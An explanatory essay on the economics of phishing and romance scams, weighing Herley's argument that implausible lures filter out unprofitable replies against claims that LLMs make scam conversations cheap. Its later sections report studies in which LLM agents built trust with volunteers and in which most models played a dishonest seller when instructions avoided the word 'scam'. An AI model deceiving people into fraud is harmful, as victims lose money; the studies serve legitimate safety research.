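# Is lure quality the bottleneck for phishing? Herley's argument and the economics of AI personalization

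## How scams make money, and what it cost to target one person before AI

Phishing is a form of fraud in which an attacker sends a deceptive message, usually an email, to make the recipient reply, click a link or give up a password. It is one of many online scams that start with an unsolicited message and end with the victim losing money. Many of the messages are crude, but security researchers have doubted for more than a decade that better writing would earn scammers more. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in 2012 that an implausible email saves the scammer work. Since 2023 the security writer Bruce Schneier, the researcher Fred Heiding and their co-authors have replied that large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can write messages and hold conversations, change what a scam costs to run. The disagreement is about which part of a scam limits its profit.

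A scam has several stages. The scammer finds targets, which may only require a list of addresses, and sends them a lure, which is a first message meant to get a reply or a click. Then comes the follow-up, which is everything the scammer must still do to get money, such as answering the victim's doubts or logging in to an account with a stolen password. If the follow-up works, a payment leaves the victim's account. The scammer then has to cash out by moving the money to where neither the victim nor the bank can recover it.

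The bottleneck is the stage where an improvement would raise profit most, which may not be the stage where most people drop out. If income were just the number of recipients multiplied by the success rate at each stage, doubling the share of recipients who reply would double income, and so would doubling the share of repliers who pay, so no stage would matter more than another. Bottlenecks appear because some stages have a fixed capacity or cost more as more people pass through them. Suppose a scammer can keep up twenty conversations and already receives two hundred replies a week. A lure that doubles the number of replies would add no income unless the extra people are likelier to pay, but an assistant who could hold another twenty conversations would add a good deal.

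### Two businesses, two kinds of message

Arguments about phishing often group password theft with scams that need far more labour. In advance-fee fraud, the scammer promises a large sum and asks for smaller payments to release it. Romance scams rely on a feigned relationship, and investment scams on invented profits. All three require a long conversation with the victim. The opening email of the "Nigerian" scam goes out to enormous numbers of people at almost no cost, but Herley writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that after the first reply the scam "devolves into a non-scalable effort in manipulation". Phishing for passwords needs only a click and a few keystrokes from the victim, without any conversation.

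The distinction between the two is less clear once the attacker has the password. In *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, Archer, Aquino and colleagues separated automated hijacking of online accounts, which runs into the millions and does little damage, from manual hijacking, which reaches the low thousands at most and does more. Manual hijackers get passwords mainly by phishing, then work through each account by hand. In the familiar "Stuck in London" message, for example, the hijacker poses as the account's owner, claims to be stranded abroad, and asks friends for money.

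Lures also come in two forms. In bulk phishing, the attacker sends the same message to very many people. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for a particular person or small group, using facts about them. Spear phishing fools more people per message, but before AI it also took someone's time, so it was worthwhile only if the extra victims brought in enough money to cover the labor.

### The price of an hour

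In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley set out to explain why so few of the internet's nearly two billion users came to harm each year when so many neglected basic precautions. Later writers still start from his explanation, which rests on how an attacker's costs grow with the number of people attacked, N. Let Y be the yield (the share of those people who succumb) and V the average sum the attacker extracts from each victim. Revenue is then N × Y × V, and profit is revenue minus the cost C(N).

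In a scalable attack, C(2N) is less than 2C(N) because, once the sending machinery exists, ten million emails cost little more than five million. In a non-scalable attack, C(2N) equals 2C(N) because each new target takes as much work as the last. Revenue doubles with the number of targets in both cases, so a scalable attacker who makes any profit makes more by targeting more people. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010) quotes Herley as saying, at the workshop where he presented the paper, "you attack everyone as often as possible". A non-scalable attacker has to choose whom to target.

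Herley used a real spam campaign to compare the reach of bulk and targeted attacks. For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and redirected some of its links to a harmless copy of the advertised online pharmacy. Over 26 days they followed almost 350 million emails, which led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,731.88. Herley took the sum as roughly $2,800. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that would pay for an hour's work on each of 386 targets. The bulk attacker therefore reaches about 900,000 times as many people for the same money.

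To earn as much as the bulk attacker, the targeted attacker has to make up that ratio through yield, value per victim, or both. With s marking the scalable attack and n the non-scalable one, the condition is:

Yn / Ys ≥ (Ns / Nn) × (Vs / Vn)

If each victim is worth the same to both attackers, the last term is 1, and the targeted attacker can make up for reaching fewer people only with a higher yield. Matching the pharmacy spam would be hard but conceivable, because it made only 28 sales from 350 million messages. The targeted attacker would need 28 successes among 386 people, or about 7%. Matching a better bulk attack, such as the greeting-card spam Herley cites, would be impossible. That spam infected 3.8 computers per million messages, so 350 million messages would produce 1,330 victims, more than the 386 people the targeted attacker can contact.

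The best evidence then available on how much personal detail improves a lure came from a 2005 experiment at Indiana University. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Jagatic and colleagues collected public data from social networks and sent students a message that seemed to come from a friend. Of those students, 72% entered their valid university password on a site that did not belong to the university. In a control group, which received the message from an invented stranger with a university address, 16% did so. The apparent friend raised the success rate 4.5-fold, from a baseline that was already high because the stranger also appeared to belong to the university. Herley commented that a 4.5-fold gain is of little help to an attacker whose reach is smaller by a factor of 100,000.

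The same figure shows how cheap personalization would have to be before a bulk attacker adopted it. The pharmacy spam earned about $0.000008 per message. Multiplying the yield by 4.5 would add 3.5 times that amount, so the extra cost per message would have to stay below three thousandths of a cent. No human work costs that little. Heiding's later experiments put the cost of an AI-written personalized email at a few cents, which is a tiny fraction of an hour's wage but still roughly a thousand times the limit. The limit is higher for anyone stealing something worth more than a $100 order of pills.

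The figure of 386 is uncertain. Herley used the campaign's revenue to estimate its cost, which assumes that the spammers broke even, and Kanich and colleagues did not know whether they had. At the retail price of spam delivery, just under $80 per million messages, the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times its revenue. That sum would pay for an hour on each of about 3,400 people. Kanich and colleagues thought it more likely that the botnet's owners were sending the spam for themselves at a much lower cost. If the cost was a tenth of the revenue, the figure falls from 386 people to 39. They also warned other researchers against applying their conversion rates to any other setting. Even at the higher cost, though, the bulk attacker reaches about 100,000 times as many people, so the argument holds even if its main input is far off.

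Targeted attacks can compete with bulk attacks if their victims are richer. If the bulk attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people but each targeted victim is worth 1,000 times as much, a tenfold advantage in yield is enough to make up the difference. This requires wealth to be concentrated among a few people whom the attacker can identify. Wealth is certainly concentrated; *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. But that makes nearly everyone else a bad target, since time spent on them lowers the average value per victim. On Herley's account, this is why most people escape spear phishing.

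Cisco's *Email Attacks* (2011) offers a worked comparison from the following year, by a company that sold protection against both kinds of attack.

| | Bulk phishing campaign | Spear-phishing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims | 8 | 2 |
| Value per victim | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Revenue | $16,000 | $160,000 |
| Cost | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Profit | $14,000 | $150,000 |

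Cisco presented this as a sign that criminals were moving to personalized attacks. Judged by Herley's condition, its figures support only the narrower conclusion that such attacks are profitable if the victims are worth enough. A spear-phishing message costs $10, close to the cost of Herley's hour of work, and a bulk message costs a fifth of a cent, so the same budget buys 5,000 times as many bulk messages. The better lure and address list raise the yield per message 250-fold, which is far too little to make up the difference. If each of the two victims had been worth $2,000, the campaign would have brought in $4,000 and lost $6,000. All of the profit comes from the assumption that a victim is worth $80,000, but elsewhere in the same document Cisco uses a "conservative" $400 per victim to estimate total spear-phishing losses.

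### Getting the money out

These calculations count a stolen password as if it were money. Herley and Dinei Florêncio, also of Microsoft Research, argued that the difficulty of getting money out of accounts, rather than of stealing passwords, limited phishing for bank passwords.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) bases its argument on a consumer protection. Under Regulation E of the US Federal Reserve, a bank customer who reports an unauthorized electronic transfer within two days loses at most $50, and many banks waive even that. If anyone with a password could send money out of an account irreversibly and without trace, a dishonest customer could move the savings to a secret account, report a theft, and collect the same sum again from the bank. Because banks still offer the guarantee, the paper concludes that such transfers must be very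 hard to make, and that banks can reverse transfers that need only a password.

Thieves get around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and forward it, often believing they have found a job. In Florêncio and Herley's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by an irreversible transfer. When the victim complains, the bank restores the $9,000 and reverses the payment to the mule. This leaves the thief with $8,100 and the mule $8,100 in debt. If the mule cannot pay, a bank absorbs the loss. Each theft therefore uses up about one mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, found that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang.

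Stolen passwords, by contrast, were plentiful. Researchers who watched a single botnet, Torpig, for ten days counted 8,310 stolen bank passwords, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Emptying that many accounts would take about 300,000 mules if each made one transfer. Cisco's security report for 2010 put the ratio of stolen credentials to available mule capacity as high as 10,000 to one. If that is even roughly right, a lure that doubled the number of stolen passwords would only give thieves more passwords they couldn't use. Florêncio and Herley (2010) concluded in *Phishing and Money Mules* that, for the same reason, a small fall in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud at all.

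Florêncio and Herley had other evidence, of mixed quality. Sellers on underground markets offered bank credentials for a few percent of the account balance or far less, which makes sense if emptying the account is the hard part. But these were asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley pointed out that no published study had observed a sale. In earlier work they had also explained the low prices differently, by the number of cheats among the sellers. The phishers' choice of targets is more persuasive, because they favored accounts that money could easily leave. In 2007 PayPal handled $12 billion in payments and was the target of 40% of phishing sites, while the four largest American financial firms by assets, Fidelity and Vanguard among them, together drew less than 1% of attacks. Fidelity alone held about a hundred times PayPal's yearly volume behind an ordinary username and password, but its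 customers seldom sent money to strangers, which was the purpose of PayPal.

Krebs objected that the main victims are the owners of small and mid-size businesses, according to the blogger jabenninghoff's *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (2012). Regulation E does not protect these businesses, and Florêncio and Herley had conceded that thieves often targeted them. The objection changes the account of who loses money much more than it changes the argument about bottlenecks, because a thief who robs a business account still has to get the money out. Krebs documented five such thefts totaling about $5 million, of which banks blocked or reversed roughly $4 million. The argument's scope is a more serious limit. Its evidence comes from American banks between about 2007 and 2011, and Florêncio and Herley made no claim beyond financially motivated attacks on US consumers' bank accounts.

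The argument also doesn't carry over easily to scams that depend on conversation. Someone who believes in a promised inheritance or a distant fiancé wires the money in person and signs for it. The payment is authorized and irreversible from the start, so the scammer has much less need of a mule. Recruiting a mule is itself a scam of this type, because the recruiter has to win over a stranger with a story about working from home and keep that stranger's trust until the transfer has gone through. In 2010, software could harvest passwords by the hundred thousand, but it could not yet win and keep a stranger's trust.

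## Herley's 2012 argument that an implausible email saves the scammer work

Herley argued in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) that advance-fee scammers often name Nigeria because the claim drives away people who would reply, take up the scammer's time and never pay. As long as a person had to win the victim's trust, every reply meant work, and most of that work earned nothing. The choice of Nigeria needed explaining because it seems to reveal the scam. Google was by then suggesting "Nigerian Scam" to anyone who typed the country's name, and a scammer who had already invented stolen millions could just as easily pretend to be in Portugal.

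### Choosing whom to pursue

Herley uses the mathematics of medical tests and radar, which also sort cases into two groups and sometimes get them wrong. A population of N people contains some viable targets, people who will yield a profit if the scammer pursues them to the end. Their share of the population is the victim density, d. A rich person is viable only if the scammer can extract the money. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain, G. Pursuing anyone else loses the cost of the attempt, C, and Herley calls these people the attacker's false positives.

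The scammer can't see who is viable, and so will ignore some viable targets and waste time on other people. Let tp be the share of viable targets the scammer pursues, and fp the share of non-viable people. The expected return is then:

(d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C) × N

The first term is the gain from viable targets, and the second is the loss on everyone else. A scammer who pursues the whole population has tp and fp both equal to 1 and makes a profit only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

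When pursuing everyone isn't profitable, the scammer has to be selective. Herley supposes that the scammer scores each person from the available clues, and that viable targets tend to score higher. Working down from the highest score, the scammer finds viable targets quickly at first, then more and more slowly. A graph of tp against fp, which statisticians call an ROC curve, therefore starts steep and flattens out. Its slope is the extra share of viable targets the scammer gains for each extra share of non-viable people the scammer pursues.

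Each step down the list adds some gains and some losses. The scammer should stop where the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is:

((1 − d) / d) × (C / G)

This slope is steeper, and the scammer should stop sooner, when victims are rarer or a failure costs more relative to what a success earns. In Herley's main example, G is nine times C. If one person in ten is viable, the best slope is 1, and the scammer pursues 81.8% of viable targets and 18.2% of everyone else. If one in a hundred is viable, the best slope is 11, and the shares drop to 34% and 1.3%. The table applies these percentages to a million people, using illustrative values of $90 for G and $10 for C. The last column shows the results if one person in a hundred is viable but the scammer is only as selective as in the one-in-ten case.

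| | 1 in 10 viable, best strategy | 1 in 100 viable, best strategy | 1 in 100 viable, old strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viable targets | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Viable targets pursued | 81,800 | 3,400 | 8,180 |
| Non-viable people pursued | 163,800 | 12,900 | 180,200 |
| Profit | $5.7 million | $177,000 | −$1.07 million |

If the density of viable targets falls tenfold, the number of victims falls about 24-fold, because there are fewer viable targets and the scammer has to ignore a larger share of them. A scammer who kept the old strategy would catch more than twice as many victims as one who used the best strategy for the lower density, but would lose over a million dollars.

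These percentages come from one curve, on which a random viable target outscores a random non-viable person 90% of the time. Herley built it from two bell curves of equal width, one for each group. The paper gives the distance between their centers as 1.18 standard deviations, but at that distance the 90% would be about 80%. The paper's results require a distance of about 1.81, so 1.18 is probably a typo with two digits swapped.

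### When victims are very rare

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic figure, in which a tenfold drop in density cuts the number of victims 1,000-fold. This holds on the 90% curve if a success is worth 100 times the cost of a failure and density falls from one in 100,000 to one in a million. At the higher density, a population of 200 million contains 2,000 viable targets, and the scammer's best strategy is to pursue 0.19% of them, or about four people. (The paper's text gives 80, which is close to the result for its 95% curve.) At the lower density, effectively nobody is left to pursue. On a 99% curve, though, the same fall in density would reduce the number of victims only about 26-fold, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how well the scammer can tell viable targets from everyone else.

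Herley doubted that scammers could reach that accuracy when victims are rare. Learning to recognize viable targets might take hundreds of examples, and a scammer who can't yet recognize them has no profitable way to collect that many. A scammer who guesses instead can greatly overestimate what a campaign will earn. In one of Herley's examples, a scammer overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the value of a success fivefold, and assumes a 99% ability to pick out victims when the true figure is 90%. The campaign earns about 6,900 times less than expected.

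Even if the prize is big enough to make up for how rare victims are, a scammer can run out of money before finding one. Suppose that each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A budget of $10,000 pays for 500 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61% (the paper prints 60.1%). Herley concluded that scammers with limited funds will pursue only people far more promising than the formula requires. He overstated the danger somewhat, because one in 1,000 is the success rate among the least promising people worth pursuing, and the others are better prospects. On the 90% curve, with the density of one in 10,000 that he assumes, the average success rate is about one in 410, which lowers the chance of going broke first to about 30%.

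Herley put the argument more simply in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2014. Suppose a scammer needs at least a share T of attempts to succeed, and a share d of people are viable targets. Any clue the scammer relies on must then be about T/d times as common among viable targets as among other people. If one attempt in 20 has to succeed and one person in 10,000 is viable, that ratio is 500. By the figures Herley cites, a positive mammogram is only 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it, even after decades of work and millions of examples. The article wrongly says that evidence which makes someone 90% likely to be viable when one person in 100 is viable gives a chance of only 0.09% when one in 100,000 is. The exact calculation gives about 0.9%, which is still far too low for a scammer who needs one success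 in 20.

### The lure as a filter

In an email scam, the scammer's work begins when somebody replies. Herley assumed that the scammer answers nearly everyone who does, so the wording of the email is the main chance to separate viable targets from the rest. People who have seen the story before, look it up or ask a sensible relative don't reply, and so take up none of the scammer's time. Herley guessed that one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or fewer, would fall for the scam, so almost everyone the email repels would never have paid.

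Herley conceded that a less outlandish email "would almost certainly gather more total responses and more viable responses", but it would still earn less, for the same reason that the old strategy in the table loses money. The scammer most needs to put off people who believe the story for a while but back out at the last step, because they take up nearly as much time as a real victim. *Spam and the separating equilibrium* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave the idea its textbook name, a separating equilibrium, in which people with different hidden traits reveal them by making different choices.

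Herley's paper makes no claim about spelling, and it cites the scammers' mastery of a foreign language as a reason not to think them stupid. The popular version of his argument, however, is about bad spelling. According to Business Insider's *There's A Reason Nigerian Scammers Are So Obvious In Their Emails*, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner's book *Think Like a Freak* treats typos as a key part of the scam. In *The clever reason scammers can't spell*, James (2019) wrote on a University of St Andrews IT blog that scammers normally make the mistakes on purpose.

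Herley recognized that the argument fails if C is zero, because false positives then do no harm and every viable target the scammer misses is lost income, so there is "little point in restraint". He thought ordinary spam came close to this. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* he argued that no attack is entirely free, since criminals would otherwise aim it at everyone all the time and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. That paper counts the cost of turning access into money as part of C, but the relevant cost for the filtering argument is that of a failed pursuit, which here means the conversation with someone who never pays. A money mule's commission, which the scammer pays only after a success, lowers G instead. A lower G makes false positives harder to afford, but if failure cost nothing, the scammer would have no reason to repel anyone.

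### Whether scammers really work this way

Herley's evidence came from a website that catalogs scam emails. Of those emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named other West African countries. He said his own inbox looked similar. These figures show that scammers do name Nigeria, which is the fact he set out to explain, but he had no data on how many people replied to any email, how long the scammers spent on them or how many paid. The catalog may also miss the more plausible lures, because people have to recognize a scam before they can report it.

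In Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, the anthropologist Radu Umbres called the missing success rates perhaps the weakest point of Herley's theory and offered a simpler explanation. The first successful scammers were presumably Nigerian, and friends and relatives copied their emails. That would also explain why the neighboring countries come next in the catalog. Scammers may also have kept the story for practical reasons. Some victims travel to check that the deal is real, and a Nigerian gang can stage a meeting with a fake minister more easily at home than in Romania. Umbres suggested that perhaps most "Nigerian" emails come from beginners who earn almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories make the money.

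The copying and filtering explanations can both be true, because a scammer can copy an email that works without knowing why it works. Herley thought scammers probably found the best strategy by trial and error. But under his model, trial and error is difficult when victims are rare, because a scammer who finds one paying victim in months can't tell whether a change of wording helped. The emails would have to improve over many years and across many scammers, as unprofitable versions fell out of use.

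In 2002, The Vindicator's *INTERNET 'Nigerian scam' has new look, victims* reported that many scammers had replaced exotic names, which most readers had learned to delete on sight, with aliases such as Dr. Peter Newton. So not every scammer was repeating the old version out of habit, and at least some wanted to look less suspicious. Nigeria still dominated the catalog a decade later, which mildly supports Herley, but only if the people sending those emails were making money. A steady supply of unsuccessful beginners would also have kept the old story going.

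Umbres proposed testing Herley's theory by checking whether scammers from elsewhere falsely claim to be in Nigeria. The anthropologist Harriet Ottenheimer and her son Davi, a security consultant, had already collected 120 scam letters in the second half of 2002 for *Urgent/Confidential—An Appeal for Your Serious and Religious Assistance* (2006). In 109 of them, the sender claimed to be African or in Africa. The Ottenheimers traced 116 of the letters, only 63 of them to Africa, so at least 42 letters with an African story came from somewhere else. Herley's theory predicts this, but the senders may have been Nigerians living abroad, and even a foreigner might choose Nigeria because its oil wealth and corruption make the story easier to believe.

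In a blog post that borrowed Herley's title, Davi Ottenheimer objected that the victims were not especially gullible. The cases he and his mother had gathered included a psychiatry professor who wired $3 million of his family foundation's money, a Michigan county treasurer who embezzled up to $1.23 million, and a former intelligence agent. Some had been warned but carried on, confident in their own judgment. Ottenheimer also called Herley's argument a tautology, little more than the claim that some fish will bite a worm.

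These cases can't show who the typical victim is, because a treasurer who steals from the county is much more likely to make the news than a pensioner who loses her savings. Broader research gives Ottenheimer some support. Police Professional's *Who fraudsters really target* (2026), a summary of a recent academic review, says that better-educated people are more exposed to investment, phishing and prize fraud, perhaps because they are overconfident. But Robinson and Edwards (2024), in *Fraudsters target the elderly*, reviewed studies with conflicting findings on education and warned that some groups may be more willing to report a loss.

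A defender of Herley can accept all of this. In the model, a viable target is anyone who ends up paying, so an overconfident professor who ignores every warning is ideal. Herley's word "gullible" describes such a person badly, but the mathematics doesn't depend on it. The argument is also not a tautology, because Herley's claim that a lure that brings in more victims can earn less money could be false.

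The two sides do disagree about how the African details affect the people who eventually pay. The Ottenheimers thought the details made the story seem authentic to Westerners with stereotyped ideas about Africa. If so, removing them would reduce the number of victims. Herley expected a blander email to attract more victims, along with a much larger number of people who reply but never pay. Researchers could settle this by sending both versions and following the replies through to payment, but no ethics board would allow them to take the money.

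In *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015), Jakobsson and Yen showed 107 people eight emails and asked them to name the main risk in each. Participants did best on the two traditional Nigerian scams. On four targeted emails, such as replies to a classified ad, between 42% and 63% gave answers that Jakobsson and Yen classed as naive. This supports Herley's view that the Nigerian story puts most people off. The study can't show whether the few who remain are more likely to pay, because participants only judged the emails. Jakobsson and Yen thought that realistic scams were replacing deliberately obvious ones.

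Many scammers in Nigeria were already using plausible lures. For *Scambaiter* (2014), Park, Jones and colleagues advertised goods on the classified ads site Craigslist for slightly more than they cost new, so that only scammers would want them. More than 13,000 scam messages arrived in three months, typically a line or two asking whether the item was still for sale. Half of the internet addresses the team recorded were in Nigeria. This fits Herley's model. A person selling a phone expects messages from strangers, so victims are more common and d is higher. C is lower because the fraud takes only a few emails before the scammer uses a fake payment notice to ask the seller to ship the goods. The scammer therefore has less reason to put anyone off.

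The same experiment casts doubt on Herley's assumption that scammers answer almost everyone. Park and colleagues replied to 8,048 of the messages and heard back only 1,626 times, about one in five. Some scammers may have abandoned their accounts or realized the replies were a trap, but they clearly didn't pursue every reply. Robinson and Edwards found signs that scammers also choose among the people who answer. They had software reply to real scammers as a kind old woman, a naive youth, a rude middle-aged man or a business professional. Across 296 scammers, the old woman drew significantly more engagement than the control replies.

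Scammers who can judge people during the conversation depend less on the lure to screen out unprofitable targets. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, start from Herley's premise that scammers avoid such targets, but in their simulations the scammer reassesses the other person after every message and can leave at any point. If two or three messages are enough to spot a doubtful prospect, a false positive wastes very little effort, and the scammer can use a lure that many more people believe.

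## The 2023 reply that AI can also conduct the conversation

Scammers can make false positives cheaper by screening people quickly or by having AI conduct the conversation. In their Wired essay *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) accepted Herley's explanation of the implausible email but expected LLMs to remove the cost of false positives.

Schneier and Raghavan wrote that computer science students everywhere were asking ChatGPT for phishing emails and testing whether these fooled more people than ordinary spam. They thought such tests missed the main risk, because scammers already had enough replies. Scammers were limited by the labor of persuading respondents to send money, which could take weeks or months.

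Schneier and Raghavan argued that one scammer with a laptop and an LLM could run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, day and night and in any language. The models' tendency to make things up, a fault in most uses, would help them improvise replies to whatever the victim said. Schneier and Raghavan also expected more people to fall for a subtle, adaptable scammer than for a story about a king's lost fortune. In Herley's terms, they predicted a lower cost of failure, C, and a higher density of viable targets, d, but they measured neither.

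Even if Herley is entirely right that a scam email's flaws usefully put people off, they are useful only while each reply takes up a person's time. Dark Reading's *Will Generative AI Kill the Nigerian Prince Scam?* pointed out that if the flaws are useful, better prose from AI may not help. The linguist Deborah Schaffer, who had studied these emails, told the magazine that she only partly believed Herley, because many scammers seemed to be doing their best in imperfect English.

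### How cheap conversation has to be

The following example uses invented inputs to show how the filter depends on C. A scammer can reach a million people, of whom 100, or one in 10,000, are viable targets. Each viable target is worth $20,000, and the scammer can identify them as well as Herley's 90% curve allows. The density, the $20 cost of a failure and the 1,000-to-one ratio of gain to cost in the first row all appear in Herley's examples. The $20,000 gain is close to the average loss reported to the FBI in 2025, which was just under $20,700 according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

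| Cost of a failure (C) | Viable people pursued | Other people pursued | Profit, best strategy | Profit, pursuing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 36% | 1.5% | $420,000 | −$18 million |
| $2 | 82% | 18% | $1.27 million | about zero |
| $0.20 | 99% | 64% | $1.84 million | $1.80 million |
| $0.02 | over 99.9% | 95% | $1.98 million | $1.98 million |

When a failed conversation costs $20, the most profitable point on the curve has a slope of about 10, and the scammer should ignore 64 of the 100 viable people. At two cents, the slope is about 0.01, and careful selection earns only about $450 more than pursuing everyone. An implausible lure then has no purpose, because each viable person it puts off costs the scammer $20,000, enough to pay for a million failed conversations.

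Cutting the cost from $20 to $2 has a smaller effect. Profit triples, but a scammer who pursued everyone would only break even, so a lure that discourages most people still helps.

The typist's wage is also only part of C. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists access to delivery infrastructure, communication delays and the difficulty of keeping up a realistic persona among the constraints on automated fraud. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that scammers often set up dating and social media profiles with identity documents costing $70 to $100. If a platform bans a $70 profile after 35 conversations, the profile adds $2 to the cost of each one, which puts the scammer back in the second row of the table however cheap the AI is.

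Cash-out can still limit the number of victims. If the scammer can launder payments from only 36 people, persuading the other 64 doesn't increase income, so AI only saves labor.

### Whether an LLM can win a stranger's trust

Gressel and colleagues tested the central part of the prediction on a scam that combines a fake romance or friendship with a fake cryptocurrency investment. They interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 held higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, mainly through scripted text messages. The other 13% included managers, technical staff and the senior operators who took the money.

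These scams already work without an implausible lure. They often open with an innocent text that seems to have reached the wrong number, and the operator then asks about the person's job, family and investments. Operators drop people who have little money, reply rarely or remain doubtful. Herley's problem of false positives remains, but operators do the filtering in the first few conversations.

In the experiment, 22 volunteers from a university community and its networks exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were human, but one was an LLM agent running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app that stood in for a fraudulent investment platform.

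The LLM persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the LLM more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some were briefly suspicious, but they accepted simple excuses even when it forgot a name or introduced itself twice.

The result is good evidence that an LLM can hold a stranger's trust for a week, but much weaker evidence that it does so better than a professional scammer. The human partners had six hours of training, while real operators have months of practice and may face violence if they miss a quota. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so part of the gap may reflect which app people wanted. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at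 least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment couldn't measure how many strangers would have stopped replying.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked it out. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight. It may also mean that people can notice the signs when they have a reason to look.

Automated filters did poorly at the same task. Gressel and colleagues tested moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta on 250 simulated dialogues from the trust-building stages, and none of the tools identified any of the dialogues as a scam. Meta's tool did flag 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. Trust-building messages look like ordinary friendly conversation, so filters that judge one message at a time have little to detect.

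### What criminals automate

Much of the labor that LLMs might replace is forced. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) cites an estimate by UN investigators that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have been forced to run online scams from compounds in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Schneier and Raghavan had asked whether replacing such workers with AI would be better or worse, since it would also let criminals defraud many more people.

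So far, scam compounds have used AI to make workers faster. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Operators used it to polish their writing, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described pilots of further automation, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once, and none described an LLM running the whole trust-building stage. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked labor was still cheaper than access to the models.

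*Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes how much one worker could do with such tools. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a scam center in Myanmar, posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. Using software built on American AI models, he typically chatted with more than 100 people in a shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. Even if he had worked 16 hours every day, he would have had about 35 seconds for each person, compared with the hour that Herley allowed for each target in 2010.

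More recent tests suggest that trafficked labor is losing its price advantage. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, ran romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models couldn't run the scams on their own, and the safeguards of the most advanced models held up. Medium-sized open models, which anyone can download, could do the work for over 90% less than human labor costs in scam centers. A 90% cut would match the step from $20 to $2 in the table, which makes a scam much more profitable but still leaves some reason to be selective.

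Short scams are even cheaper. Squire, working for the security company F-Secure, had ten LLMs play a seller who offers free furniture online, collects a delivery fee of up to $70 and never delivers. Each model held 120 conversations with a copy of itself playing the buyer. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations, usually by the third turn. That rate is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because Squire had instructed every buyer to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery.

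The cost is more informative. Running both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. By Herley's formula, and ignoring other costs, a scammer who gains $70 from each victim could profit from talking to everyone if more than about one person in 4,700 paid. If a worker earning $7.25 an hour spent ten minutes on each person instead, more than about one in 59 would have to pay. Automation may therefore matter most for frauds too small to cover a person's wages.

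Squire's results are less reassuring about safeguards than those of Francis, Bright and Gallacher. Eight of the ten models played the dishonest seller in almost every conversation, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually agreed to take payment only on delivery, and xAI's Grok refused every time. Squire's instructions never used the word "scam", which may explain part of the difference from Francis, Bright and Gallacher's results.

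By September 2026, criminals had gone further than the insiders had described in 2025. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (2026) says Anthropic reported that scammers had filled fake dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas, which had interacted with 25,000 people. *Przerażająca ewolucja oszustw randkowych* (2026), an article about Anthropic's findings in the Polish technology magazine iMagazine, says the AI conducted the conversations and a human stepped in briefly to make the persona seem authentic. This is close to what Schneier and Raghavan predicted, but the number of people contacted doesn't show how many paid.

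The work that people still do could become the new limit. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists always handled the final request for money, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation. If AI brings many more targets to that stage, the specialists may not be able to handle them all. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, also found that automation in the romance-fraud trade still needed considerable human review. Some forum members thought a saturated market was making real human contact more valuable. Herley had also warned that victim density can fall as more attackers compete for the same people.

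### What the FBI's figures can show

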